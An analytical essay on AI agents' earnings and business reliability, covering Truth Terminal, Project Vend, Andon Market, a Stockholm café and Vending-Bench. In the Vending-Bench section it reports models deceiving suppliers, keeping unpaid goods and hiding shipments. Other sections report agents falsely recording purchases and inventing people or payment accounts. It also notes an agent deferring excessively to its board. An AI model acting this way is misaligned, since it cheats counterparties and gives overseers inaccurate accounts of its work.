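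Popular songs became more popular, and unpopular ones less so, in every world where people could see the counts. Different songs won in different worlds. Both effects grew stronger when the experimenters listed the songs in order of popularity. Quality, which they measured by a song's success among people who couldn't see the counts, still had some influence. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could have almost any result.

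Followers, likes and prices are visible on X and on a blockchain, and Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets than in their experiment. If so, Truth Terminal could have been one of the best AI personas of 2024 and still have needed a lot of luck. If the year were rerun, Andreessen might follow a different bot. Studying what Truth Terminal did well therefore won't show how to repeat its success.

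### New firsts and smaller crowds

One reply is that novelty comes back whenever an AI does something for the first time. Some evidence supports this. In late January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, which Fortune (2026) describes as a kind of Reddit for AI agents. Most of its users were agents built with OpenClaw, open-source software that runs on a person's own computer. The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral* reports that trading in agent tokens on Base surged at the same time. A memecoin called MOLT reached a market value of $93 million, then fell 75% within days, according to DL News' *What is Moltbook?*.

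Attention returned about a year after the first boom, but MOLT's peak was about a thirtieth of Eliza's. Its buyers were betting on a joke about a website rather than giving money to any agent.

The closest thing to a repeated test is the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents work together on goals such as raising money for charity. The agents raised about $2,000 in 2025. In 2026, with much more capable models and 29 campaign pages, they raised $510 from 17 donors, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to a smaller audience, since most of the 2025 donations came from people following the experiment. She adds that a fundraiser run by AI is less novel now that people use agents at work.

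The 2025 and 2026 results aren't directly comparable, because human visitors could talk to the agents in the village's chat and help them in 2025 but not in 2026. According to Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, the agents also had to follow a strict rule against unsolicited outreach to people. A charity under the same restrictions would raise less too. Still, the result shows that better models don't make up for a missing audience, at least when they aren't allowed to look for one.

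Agents that openly present themselves as AI have also made sales because of their story. In February 2026 an operator gave his agent, Earendel, $50 and challenged it to earn the price of a $750 computer. His diary, *I gave my AI agent $50*, reports that the agent made $880.30 in a week selling collections of chatbot prompts. One collection was free and the other cost $12 or whatever the buyer wanted to pay. At those prices, the 26 paid sales would have brought in at most $312, so the other $568 or so was effectively tips. The five largest payments came to about $520. The operator thinks people were "voting for the experiment", and he credits the storytelling for the sales. His own Reddit post about it drew more than 200,000 views, and he noticed the traffic fading within a day or two.

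Felix, another OpenClaw agent, did far better. In an interview with The Next New Thing, it put its lifetime revenue at $177,417, mostly from a guide to hiring an AI and from products sold on a marketplace for agents' skills. Mixergy's *How Nat Eliason’s OpenClaw earned $177,417* reports that the business, run by Nat Eliason, took in nearly $200,000 in about two months. That is several times Andreessen's gift to Truth Terminal, and the customers received something in return. OpenClaw Report, an unsigned commentary and not a strong source, argues that the revenue stems from Eliason's fame and that Felix's best month came after a widely seen interview.

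Felix is good evidence that publicity could still bring an AI agent substantial money in 2026, but it doesn't help much in estimating how often that happens, because Felix is famous for making the money.

### Whether a more persuasive system could create demand

The other reply is that a better system could make itself popular instead of waiting for luck. *Leading the Herd Astray*, the sequel to the music experiment, gives this some support. In it, 12,207 people saw false download counts that ranked the less popular songs above the more popular ones. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. An agent with enough fake accounts could try the same trick, and human promoters of memecoins already do. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* describes one of their methods, wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to make a coin look actively traded.

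However, getting people to look is easier than getting them to pay. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme et al., 2012) reanalysed the original music data and found that popularity affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. If donors behave the same way, fake popularity would win an agent an audience, but the agent would still have to persuade that audience to donate. Better models may well be good at this kind of persuasion. The AI Village agents had little chance to demonstrate it because they couldn't approach anyone.

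An AI system could also run thousands of personas at once and keep whatever the luckiest one made. This is a more serious objection to the statistics above than greater charm, because someone running that many personas cares about their mean and maximum earnings and hardly about the median. Whether the strategy is profitable depends on how much each persona costs.

Repeatedly launching plain memecoins looks like a bad bet. Marino and colleagues put the cost of a pump.fun launch at a few dollars, so the 150 launches needed for one graduation would cost several hundred. The creator receives 0.3% of the money traded, which is only about $40 for a coin that attracts just enough buying to graduate, though heavily traded coins earn more. Creators can profit more reliably by buying their own coins early and selling them to later buyers, which is closer to a swindle than to a windfall. Marino and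 colleagues found creators doing this systematically.

Personas might be a better bet than coins, since language models can now write jokes and answer fans at very little cost. But the thousand attempts wouldn't be independent. The peaks of January 2025 suggest that most of the money arrives during a few weeks of general excitement, so a thousand personas in a quiet month could all fail. Other operators would also have the same models and would compete for the same people's attention.

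## Dividing the earnings between the agent and its operator

"The AI earned it" can mean that the AI did the work, that the money would not have come without the AI, or that the AI can spend the money. The first two are roughly true of Truth Terminal's grant, but Ayrey held the bitcoin. In the first phase of the shop experiment, Anthropic told Claudius that it was "the owner of a vending machine", but this gave Claudius no legal title to anything.

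The division matters for any forecast because a better model improves only the work that the model does. If an agent's earnings come mostly from its operator's money, reputation and judgement, those earnings will grow slowly as models improve, and another operator with the same model may earn nothing.

### What each side puts in

At least eight contributions can come from different parties. The best-documented cases are Claudius's shop and Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique that Andon Labs opened in April 2026 with an AI agent, Luna, as manager. The table draws on Anthropic for Claudius. For Andon Market, it draws on Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) and Sherwood News' interview with Luna, *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*.

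| Contribution | Claudius's shop, second phase | Andon Market |
|---|---|---|
| Starting capital | the experimenters | Andon Labs, which provided $100,000 and signed a three-year lease |
| Accounts and identity | the experimenters | Andon Labs, including a corporate card |
| The idea | the experimenters | Andon Labs chose to open a shop; Luna chose the brand and the stock |
| Decisions | Claudius and two other agents | Luna day to day |
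| Approval | a person for purchases, another agent for finances | Andon Labs for major decisions |
| Physical work | Andon Labs and office staff | shop staff |
| Rescue from mistakes | Anthropic's staff and Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| Running costs | Andon Labs supplied the machines and software | Andon Labs supplies the computing |

The rows affect one another. Claudius's shop lost money on tungsten cubes at first but later made a profit on some of them. Anthropic says this became much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave the cubes itself. In the sales records, that profit would appear as the agents' earnings, although a large part of it came from a machine that Andon Labs paid for. Similarly, if a shop's profit leaves out the cost of running the model, the operator is subsidizing part of that profit.

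Publicity could be added to the table as a ninth row. The agent Earendel wrote the chatbot prompts it sold, but its operator wrote the Reddit post that publicised the experiment.

Counting decisions is a poor way to divide the credit because some decisions put far more money at risk than others. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna reports making dozens of decisions a day, such as ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards, most of them without human input. Andon Labs made far fewer decisions, but these included how much money to risk and whether to open a shop. A bad order of greeting cards costs perhaps a hundred dollars, while a bad three-year lease in San Francisco could use up the whole budget.

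### Three tests

A simple way to assess a contribution is to imagine the same project without it.

One way to judge the agent's share of the earnings is to ask what it would have sold without people. Claudius would have sold nothing. It couldn't put a drink in a fridge, and it couldn't pay suppliers because Anthropic withheld a payment interface to make it check with a person before every purchase. But nearly any business would sell nothing without people, so it is more useful to remove one human job at a time. Andon Market is close to Claudius's shop without the purchase check. Its agent, Luna, has a corporate card and, by its own account, places ordinary orders without asking anyone. The shop has stayed open, though it had not made a profit by August 2026. So a shop can operate without a person confirming each purchase, but nobody has yet opened one without people to stock the shelves.

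A human manager with $100,000 and a lease could also have opened a boutique selling candles and books. Without Luna, Andon Market would lose the AI's labour, which a salaried manager could replace, and the visitors who come because an AI runs the shop. According to Luna's post, some customers do come out of curiosity. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run a shop that keeps its AI manager secret, or one that advertises an AI manager but secretly employs a person. The second would be dishonest, but it would show how much of the takings depend on advertising an AI manager.

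**Replacing the AI with a simple script** tests whether earning the money required intelligence. HustleGPT, one of the earliest attempts to have a language model make money, does worst on this test. In March 2023 the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, a budget of $100 and told it to make as much money as it legally could. He promised to do whatever it told him, as long as it involved no manual labour. GPT-4 proposed a website that would recommend environmentally friendly products and earn commission on sales. Fall set it up and posted about the project on Twitter, where followers soon offered to invest.

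A script that picked at random from a list of side businesses might have earned about as much as the agent. A commission website is a standard suggestion, and most of the early money came from people following the story, not from customers. But those followers had to believe that a clever AI was in charge, so the script would have had to pass for one.

Truth Terminal's grant passes this test because no simple script in 2024 could have bargained with Andreessen in public and amused him. The tokens that strangers later sent to its wallet mostly fail the test, because a script that displayed the wallet's address would have advertised the senders' coins equally well.

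Changing only the model would be a cleaner experiment than any of these, and operators do change models. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August 2026. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published that December, shows the name of a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, on the shop's screen. Comparing the months before and after the change would give some evidence of the model's share, although Christmas shopping and fading novelty would make the result less clear. Claudius's improvement is even harder to attribute because Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the number of agents during overlapping periods, and the staff grew tired of pestering it for discounts.

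### The Shapley value

The tests can produce shares that don't sum to the total. If a project fails without the agent and also fails without the operator, each appears to have earned all the money. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a joint result by calculating how much the total rises when each party joins, averaged over every order in which the parties could join.

Suppose an operator alone would make $2,000, the agent alone would make nothing, and together they make $10,000.

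| Order of joining | Operator adds | Agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, then agent | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Agent, then operator | $10,000 | $0 |
| Average | $6,000 | $4,000 |

So the agent is credited with $4,000 and the operator with $6,000. For two parties the calculation reduces to

agent's credit = (T + a − o) / 2

where T is what they make together, a is what the agent would make alone and o is what the operator would make alone.

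If the agent alone could make $2,000, its credit becomes ($10,000 + $2,000 − $2,000) / 2, or $5,000, and the operator also gets $5,000. Each extra dollar the agent could make alone moves fifty cents of credit from the operator to the agent, so a more independent agent can earn more credit even if the total stays at $10,000.

Credit can also be negative. If a shop would make $1,000 under a human shopkeeper but loses $1,000 with an agent in charge, the agent's credit is (−$1,000 + $0 − $1,000) / 2 = −$1,000, and the operator's is zero.

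The arithmetic is easy, but it depends on what the bot and Ayrey would each have received alone, which nobody knows. The bot alone would have received none of Andreessen's $50,000, since it had no account of its own. If Ayrey alone would also have received nothing, each is credited with $25,000. But Andreessen was already giving small research grants to people doing similar experiments, so Ayrey might have got $10,000 for some other project, which would reduce the bot's credit to $20,000. There is no way to find out, because Ayrey did not apply for a grant without the bot in 2024.

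The split also depends on who counts as a party. Suppose the operator in the first example is really two people, one who supplies the money and one who runs the accounts. Together they make $2,000 without the agent and $10,000 with it, and any other combination makes nothing. The agent now adds $8,000 if it joins last, which happens in a third of the possible orders, and nothing otherwise. Its credit falls from $4,000 to about $2,667, even though it does the same work, and each person gets about $3,667. Someone who wanted to make the agent look unimportant could reduce its credit further by counting more people whose work was necessary, such as the staff of the power station.

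Luck is another problem, because the $10,000 is one result and the same pair might make $50 on a second attempt. Where a few windfalls dominate, the inputs to the Shapley value should be averages over many attempts, but few operators have made that many. The Shapley value also does not determine who can spend the money, so an agent may deserve credit for $4,000 and have access to none of it.

### How much the humans decided

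Blockworks reported in October 2024 that Truth Terminal wrote its posts and Ayrey approved them before they were published. According to Protos, Ayrey admitted that the bot was semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion.

Approving posts can be a small contribution or a very large one. If only one draft in twenty is funny, most people will stop reading a bot that posts everything. With a person of good taste picking the posts, the same account could be funny every day. The model still writes every word, but it looks like a much better writer than it is. How much of the persona was Ayrey's work therefore depends on how many drafts he rejected and whether he rejected them for being dull or only for being dangerous.

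Blockworks also guessed that Ayrey had nudged the bot towards Andreessen, which would fit his role in the lead-up to both the grant and the GOAT endorsement. But after seeing the bot's background logs, Andreessen believed that it really did talk that way. Ayrey probably deserves much of the credit for when and to whom the bot spoke, and less for what it said.

A person checked Claudius's purchases, and a second agent, Seymour Cash, reviewed its financial decisions. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but granted about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the business started to make money despite Seymour. An approval step adds value only when it stops something bad, and Anthropic doesn't report how many purchases people approved or refused.

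The people's value is clearer in cases where they stopped the agents from making a mistake. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. That one-sentence warning could have been worth more than the shop's takings for the week.

Who makes the decisions at Andon Market is more disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes the company's shops as having no human "decision-makers". Luna does make many decisions, such as haggling with suppliers and giving a customer a free sweatshirt in return for a YouTube video, as RetailWire reports. But Luna told Sherwood News that it sends large purchases and changes to opening hours or policy to its board at Andon Labs, so humans are involved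 in at least the most important decisions.

People have also handled smaller tasks that the agent didn't. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants who greet customers and restock shelves. When an NBC News reporter tried to buy a candle by talking to Luna, it asked which candle, but the candle had no label. An Andon Labs employee was helping a customer check out that day.

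The most closely reported decision is the firing of an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so it only issued warnings and arranged training. Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

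The firing that headlines attributed to an AI would not have happened when it did without the people involved. Petersson told reporters that a human boss would have acted much earlier, so Luna's main effect was probably to keep the employee in the job longer.

Some of the human involvement came from Luna asking for help it didn't need. Luna told Sherwood News that a board member had criticised it for being too cautious about prices and stock, and had told it to do the analysis and stop deferring everything. If Luna's account is accurate, a record of every human approval would understate its ability.

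Luna's account of its own independence is weak evidence, however. In the same interview, it called itself the shop's owner and said that Andon Labs owns the shop. Its voice assistant had said it would call the journalist back, although the system couldn't make outgoing calls. When someone on the forum Hacker News asked for logs separating human decisions from AI decisions, Luna replied with a blog post describing them, which is much weaker evidence than the logs themselves would be.

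### What a blockchain record leaves out

A blockchain's public log of every payment can't be used to tell whether an agent or its operator signed a payment if both have the same private key, because their signatures are equally valid.

Yu and colleagues sorted ten investment projects by how much of their trading an outsider could see. Four had public wallet addresses, two published only dashboards or posts about their trades, and four had no public wallets. The public addresses did not reveal who had made the trades. Reading the code would not have helped much, because each operator of an ElizaOS agent chooses from more than 90 optional add-ons and keeps that choice private. Even if an agent has a trading add-on, its operator may still place the trades manually.

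Timing can help show whether a person prompted an agent's actions. OpenClaw, the software behind most of the agents on Moltbook, wakes an agent on a timer, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person's prompting would break the rhythm. The same idea could apply to trades, though not to the end-of-day balances that Yu and colleagues used. But timing can't distinguish clever software from simple software or reveal an operator who writes detailed instructions in advance, and anyone who wants to hide can add random delays.

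Yu and colleagues had no way to check from outside, so they interviewed core developers of ElizaOS and Virtuals. The ElizaOS team originally wanted to combine social media chatter, blockchain data and private information into trading signals for small memecoins. By the time of the interviews, they were aiming for a "trust marketplace", in which people contribute private knowledge and agents turn it into advice. The Virtuals team said that successful agents had founders who used their real names and knew about trading, and that purely technical teams struggled. Both teams described genuinely autonomous trading as rare.

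If they are right, the human contribution is the valuable one. A skilled trader can make money without an agent, which raises o in the Shapley formula and lowers the agent's credit. The interviews deserve some weight because developers of agent software have little reason to play down what agents can do. But these developers were explaining why most buyers had lost money, and it is more comfortable for them to say that the founders lacked expertise than that the platform doesn't work. Yu and colleagues don't treat the interviews as representative. The interviews also concern the models of 2025, and evidence about LLMs' trading ability goes out of date quickly.

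### How sealed hardware could prove autonomy

An operator who wanted to prove that software controlled a wallet could use a trusted execution environment, a sealed area inside a processor. Other programs on the computer, including the operator's own, can't read or change what is inside.

1. The operator publishes the agent's code and loads it into the sealed area.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the code, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character.
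3. The agent's code creates the wallet's private key inside the sealed area and never lets it out.
4. The processor signs a statement that code with this fingerprint controls this wallet. It signs with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
5. Anyone can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the published code.

If all this holds, every payment from the wallet came from that code, because the operator doesn't have the key needed to sign one by hand.

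But the code may still let the operator send the agent messages. If the operator sends "buy GOAT" and the agent obeys, the proof remains valid even though a human made the decision. The published code therefore has to block such messages or record them where outsiders can see them. Many agents also send their questions to a language model on another company's servers, outside the seal, so the proof covers only what the code did with the answers. The operator can also switch the computer off, and researchers with physical access to such chips have extracted secrets from them.

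Yu and colleagues list several other methods that future projects could adopt. One is a signed record linking each trade to the output that caused it. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which can show mathematically that a particular program produced a result while keeping the program's private details hidden. This would suit traders who don't want to reveal their strategies, but such proofs still take a lot of computation to produce for large language models.

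Even a perfect proof would only show what initiated a payment. A sealed agent could be trading its operator's money using its operator's strategy, and the operator would then deserve most of the credit for the profits.

### Human firms also depend on others

A natural reply is that every business depends on others. A bakery needs a mill, a landlord and a bank, but the baker still earns money and the bakery can still grow. By this reasoning, Claudius's need for someone to fill the fridge is very weak evidence about how much an agent could eventually earn.

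I think this reply is correct as far as it goes, but some kinds of dependence are easier to buy off than others.

Luna can't replace Andon Labs, which employs the staff, owns the shop and supplies the computing. It could, however, advertise for a new shop assistant. Fortune reports that the agent that runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm posted job listings, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers.

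The Shapley value captures part of this difference. Suppose an agent and an operator make $10,000 together and nothing apart, so each is credited with $5,000. If a second operator would do equally well, the agent's credit rises to about $6,667 and each operator's falls to about $1,667. With nine interchangeable operators, the agent gets $9,000. At present, however, operators can usually change agents, while agents can't change operators. Anyone can rent the model behind Luna, for example, and by the same logic an operator with a choice of equally good agents deserves most of the credit.

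Human help also limits earnings only if the amount needed grows with the business. If each order takes ten minutes of a person's time, one person working 40 hours a week can handle 240 orders, which bring in $4,800 at an average of $20 each or $480,000 at an average of $2,000. The operator can hire more people, but at $30 an hour, each order costs $5 in wages. On a $20 order, that would take most of the $7 left by a 35% margin, which is roughly the margin Luna told Sherwood News it was aiming for. On a $2,000 order, it would hardly matter. Wages are therefore the main limit on an agent that sells cheap goods and needs frequent help, while an agent that makes a few large deals could depend on people for every one and still handle large sums.

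Some of an agent's dependence on people is also its operator's choice. Anthropic gave Claudius no payment interface because it wanted a person to check purchases, and a few months later Andon Labs gave Luna a corporate card. Both models may have been able to place an order unaided, so the purchase check reflects how much the experimenters trusted Claudius and is only indirect evidence of what it could do. The forgotten attendance policy is better evidence of a real limit, because Luna had the authority to act on the policy but needed a person to remind it that the policy existed.

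## Whether agents can run a business reliably enough to profit

A business has to make money week after week, so its profits depend on how reliably it is run. The best evidence about AI agents comes from Andon Labs, which has put them in charge of vending machines, a boutique and a café. The company mainly tests new models for AI labs before release, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, so its shops are experiments and don't have to cover their costs. The vending work is especially useful because Andon Labs has repeated much the same task with newer models.

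### Project Vend's first month

Claudius began in early 2025 with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, change prices, talk to customers on the office chat service and email wholesalers, who were really Andon Labs staff. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

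After a trial of about a month, Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the AI agent Claudius to run a vending business. Claudius found suppliers quickly, even for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and refused orders for dangerous goods. But it often missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

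The steepest loss came from the metal cubes, because Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

At the end of March, the agent invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and then promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Nobody worked out what triggered this. Anthropic nevertheless expected better tools, clearer instructions and smarter models to fix most of the failures.

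### What made the second phase profitable

The second phase tested that prediction. Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and the business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Anthropic said this expansion came before the business could reliably make money on its most popular products. By December 2025, losing weeks had become rare.

Anthropic changed other things besides the models, and these fixes give some idea of what helped. The inventory system now showed what Claudius had paid for each item, which made it harder to sell at a loss by accident. Payment links let Claudius collect money before ordering anything. It also had to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. The prices and delivery times it quoted increased and became more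 realistic.

An older model would probably have benefited from these changes too. But tools help only if the model uses them properly, and Claudius could keep notes in the first phase but didn't stick to its decision about discounts, so the newer models probably account for some of the improvement. To find out how much, Anthropic would have needed to run Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools, or Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones, and compare the profits. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal did try the set-ups from both phases, but they were mostly trying to get things for free.

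The manager agent, Seymour Cash, probably deserves little credit. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of a sale. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had the same weaknesses, and the two agents sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" overnight.

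The shop's results also improved partly because Anthropic's staff tired of haggling, and that gain could disappear with new customers. The shop had a captive market of office workers who enjoyed ordering strange things from an AI. Anthropic mentions no rent and no charge for running the models. An agent with decent tools could make a small profit under these conditions, but few real shops have them.

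### Vending-Bench

Vending-Bench, a simulation built by Andon Labs, gives a clearer view of the models because the task stays the same. An agent starts with $500 and one machine, and its score is the money it holds when a simulated year is over. It has to negotiate with suppliers and set prices. Andon Labs runs each model six times and takes the average. These are the results for the current version of the test in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from late September:

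| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting money |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |

All five models made a large profit, and the best ended with 31 times its starting money. Newer models don't always do better, since Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5. The multiple of 31 is a poor guide to growth because one machine can sell only so many drinks. A second year would probably add another $15,000 or so rather than turn $15,000 into $480,000.

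Some of the simulated profit came from cheating. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Real suppliers would stop delivering or go to court, and it is unclear how much of the profit would remain if they did.

The simulation also has no shop assistants, no building permits and no office full of people trying to trick the agent. A real shop has problems that the simulation's designers may not think to include. For example, when an Anthropic employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The AI labs may also train their models to do well on tests like this one. They care enough about the scores that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has used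 a Vending-Bench result to mock Anthropic.

Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs thinks the real vending business is close to solved. In June 2026 he said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). Petersson has an interest in agents looking capable, but his claim covers only a simple business, and both the simulation and the second phase of Project Vend make it believable.

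Petersson was more cautious about anything complicated. Before the interview, about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune had asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo was not fooled by a forged letter on hotel notepaper, but it lost track of several orders among the dozens of requests and recorded items as bought when it had not bought them. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. He said the agent was very good at a single task but struggled with a hundred at once. He guessed AI could replace people at a company like Walmart in about two years, and in health care in about five.

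### Andon Market

Andon Market is a much harder test than an office fridge because it has staff, rent and passers-by who can shop elsewhere. It opened on 10 April 2026, and the rent is $7,500 a month, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). In the first weeks, Luna made mistakes with the staff's schedules and kept ordering candles. Luna predicted a profit within three months, but KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that the founders thought this unlikely. The store did not make a profit in that time.

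Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that just under $62,000 of the original $100,000 remained after about four months. The shop had sold 800 products for about $25,000, which was less than the fees of about $26,000 for running Luna's model.

The shop is far from making a profit. It sells about 200 products a month, or seven a day, and takes in about $6,250. That is less than its rent, before counting the goods, the staff and the AI.

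Now suppose Luna achieves the 35% margin it was aiming for.

- Sales of $6,250 leave about $2,200 after paying for the goods.
- Rent and model fees come to $14,000 a month, so the shop would need sales of $40,000 to cover them, more than six times what it has.
- Two full-time workers at an assumed $20 an hour add about $6,900, which raises the necessary sales to about $60,000, nearly ten times the present level.

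The real loss is probably larger than the missing $38,000. The starting money plus four months of sales, minus rent and model fees, comes to $69,000. The reported balance is only $7,000 lower, and $7,000 could not have paid two workers for four months, let alone bought stock. Andon Labs formally employs the workers, so it may pay their wages, or some other bills, from a different account.

Luna made mistakes that a sensible shopkeeper would avoid. It priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48, although the label underneath gave the normal price as $25. It planned to have no price tags, so that customers would have to pick up a telephone and ask it for prices, but the staff ignored this and displayed prices. Luna also failed to get permits for the awning and the shop sign, which an employee said a human manager would have done long ago.

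These mistakes surely lost some sales, but correcting them would not multiply sales by six. The store lead told Axios, "We're not pushing sales", which surely didn't help either. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, complains that the shop has no clear purpose except to market Andon Labs. If he is right, the advertising could be worth more to Andon Labs than the shop loses, but that would not be evidence that Luna can run a profitable boutique.

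The model fees are a different problem because an operator can reduce them. At $26,000 for four months, Luna costs about $78,000 a year, which is probably close to a San Francisco shop manager's salary. In 2025 Anthropic argued that an AI manager would not have to be perfect, only competitive with people at a lower cost. Luna is not obviously cheaper, but it is instructed to work proactively around the clock, which seems excessive for a shop that sells seven items a day. The fees depend on how much text the model reads and writes, so they might rise only a little if sales grew tenfold. Rent is also fixed, but using the model less would not reduce it.

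### The Stockholm café

The café's manager, Mona, started on Google's Gemini model with a budget of about $21,000. It handled the preparations well, arranging electricity and internet, advertising for baristas, obtaining permits for outdoor seating and opening accounts with bakery wholesalers. The café opened in mid-April 2026. By 12 May it had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*.

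Those early figures make Mona look worse than it was, since any new café has to spend money before it opens. But Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, four first-aid kits and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window, saying Mona forgot old orders once they no longer fit in it.

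By November, start-up costs no longer explained much of the café's failure to profit. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many days the model fees matched or exceeded revenue, as Tuutti reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026). A free model would not have made the café profitable. If ten customers spend $10 each, the café takes in $100, less than a day's pay for a barista in Stockholm.

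Customers seem to have lost interest after the opening. A commentator who posts as Sensemaker put sales in the first two weeks at 44,000 Swedish kronor, a little under $5,000. The source is weak, but the figure is compatible with the $5,700 total in May. If both are right, the café took in about $340 a day at first, which fewer than ten customers buying coffee could hardly match. Luna had acknowledged in a post, 13 days after its San Francisco shop opened, that novelty brings people in only once.

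### How errors compound

Running a shop takes thousands of small steps, and a common argument holds that even rare errors make such long tasks hopeless. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets n steps in a row right with probability

p^n

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it will complete a 100-step task about 90% of the time and a 1,000-step task about 37% of the time. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points per step therefore allows tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

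However, the formula greatly underestimates an agent's chances of running a shop, because it counts any mistake as the end of the task, while in a shop someone can usually correct it. Even at 99.9% reliability per step, an agent would complete 10,000 steps without a mistake only about once in 22,000 attempts. Luna and Mona made plenty of mistakes and still kept their shops open for months.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake at each step with probability e, and that it or someone else catches and repairs a share r of the mistakes in time. The chance of getting through n steps with no lasting mistake is then

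(1 − e(1 − r))^n

If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps (e) and catches 90% of its mistakes (r), its chance of completing 100 steps without an uncaught mistake is 0.999^100, or about 90%. An agent that makes mistakes on 0.1% of steps and catches none has the same chance.

Even a lasting mistake usually costs some money but doesn't shut down the business. If a shopkeeper makes 1,000 decisions a month, gets 1% of them wrong and loses $20 each time, the mistakes cost $200 a month. The shopkeeper would almost never have a perfect month, but $200 is small next to $7,500 in rent. What matters here is the average cost of a mistake, at least as long as no single mistake can empty the account.

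In another respect, the formula can be too optimistic, because mistakes are not independent. When Vendo falsely recorded that it had bought something, it had no reason to buy it later, so one false note led to further failures. Having a second agent check the work may not help much if both run on the same model. If two reviewers each miss 10% of mistakes, only 1% get past both when they err independently, but the full 10% do when they miss the same ones. Seymour and Claudius seem closer to the latter case, since both supported the illegal onion contract.

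### Which failures a better model would cure

The shops' problems have different causes, and some have little to do with the AI.

| Failure | Likely main cause | Would a better model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Mona's gloves and napkins | memory | yes, and so would a stock list |
| Luna's forgotten attendance policy | memory | yes |
| Vendo's lost orders | memory, with too many tasks at once | yes |
| Claudius's sales below cost | judgment and poor tools | yes, though better tools also helped |
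| Luna's $48 book and missing price tags | judgment | probably |
| The awning and sign permits | unclear | probably |
| Rent above takings at Andon Market | the choice of business | only if the agent could change the plan |
| Fewer than ten sales a day at the café | lack of customers | a little |

Memory lapses should be the easiest failures to fix. Longer context windows help, but an agent can also look things up in the ordinary inventory software that shops have used for decades. Claudius improved once it had such software. A better model would help mainly by being more likely to check the records without a reminder.

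Judgment is harder because some bad decisions may not come from a lack of intelligence. Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave so much away because it was trained to be helpful. A smarter model with the same training might still give away tungsten cubes. The models that cheated suppliers on Vending-Bench made the opposite mistake. A shopkeeper has to refuse unreasonable discounts and still pay the wholesaler, and neither Claudius nor those later models could be trusted to do both.

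Luna could not get approval for an awning, but Mona got permits for outdoor seating in Stockholm, so at least some agents can get permits. The two agents ran on different models and dealt with different city governments, and either difference could explain why only Mona succeeded.

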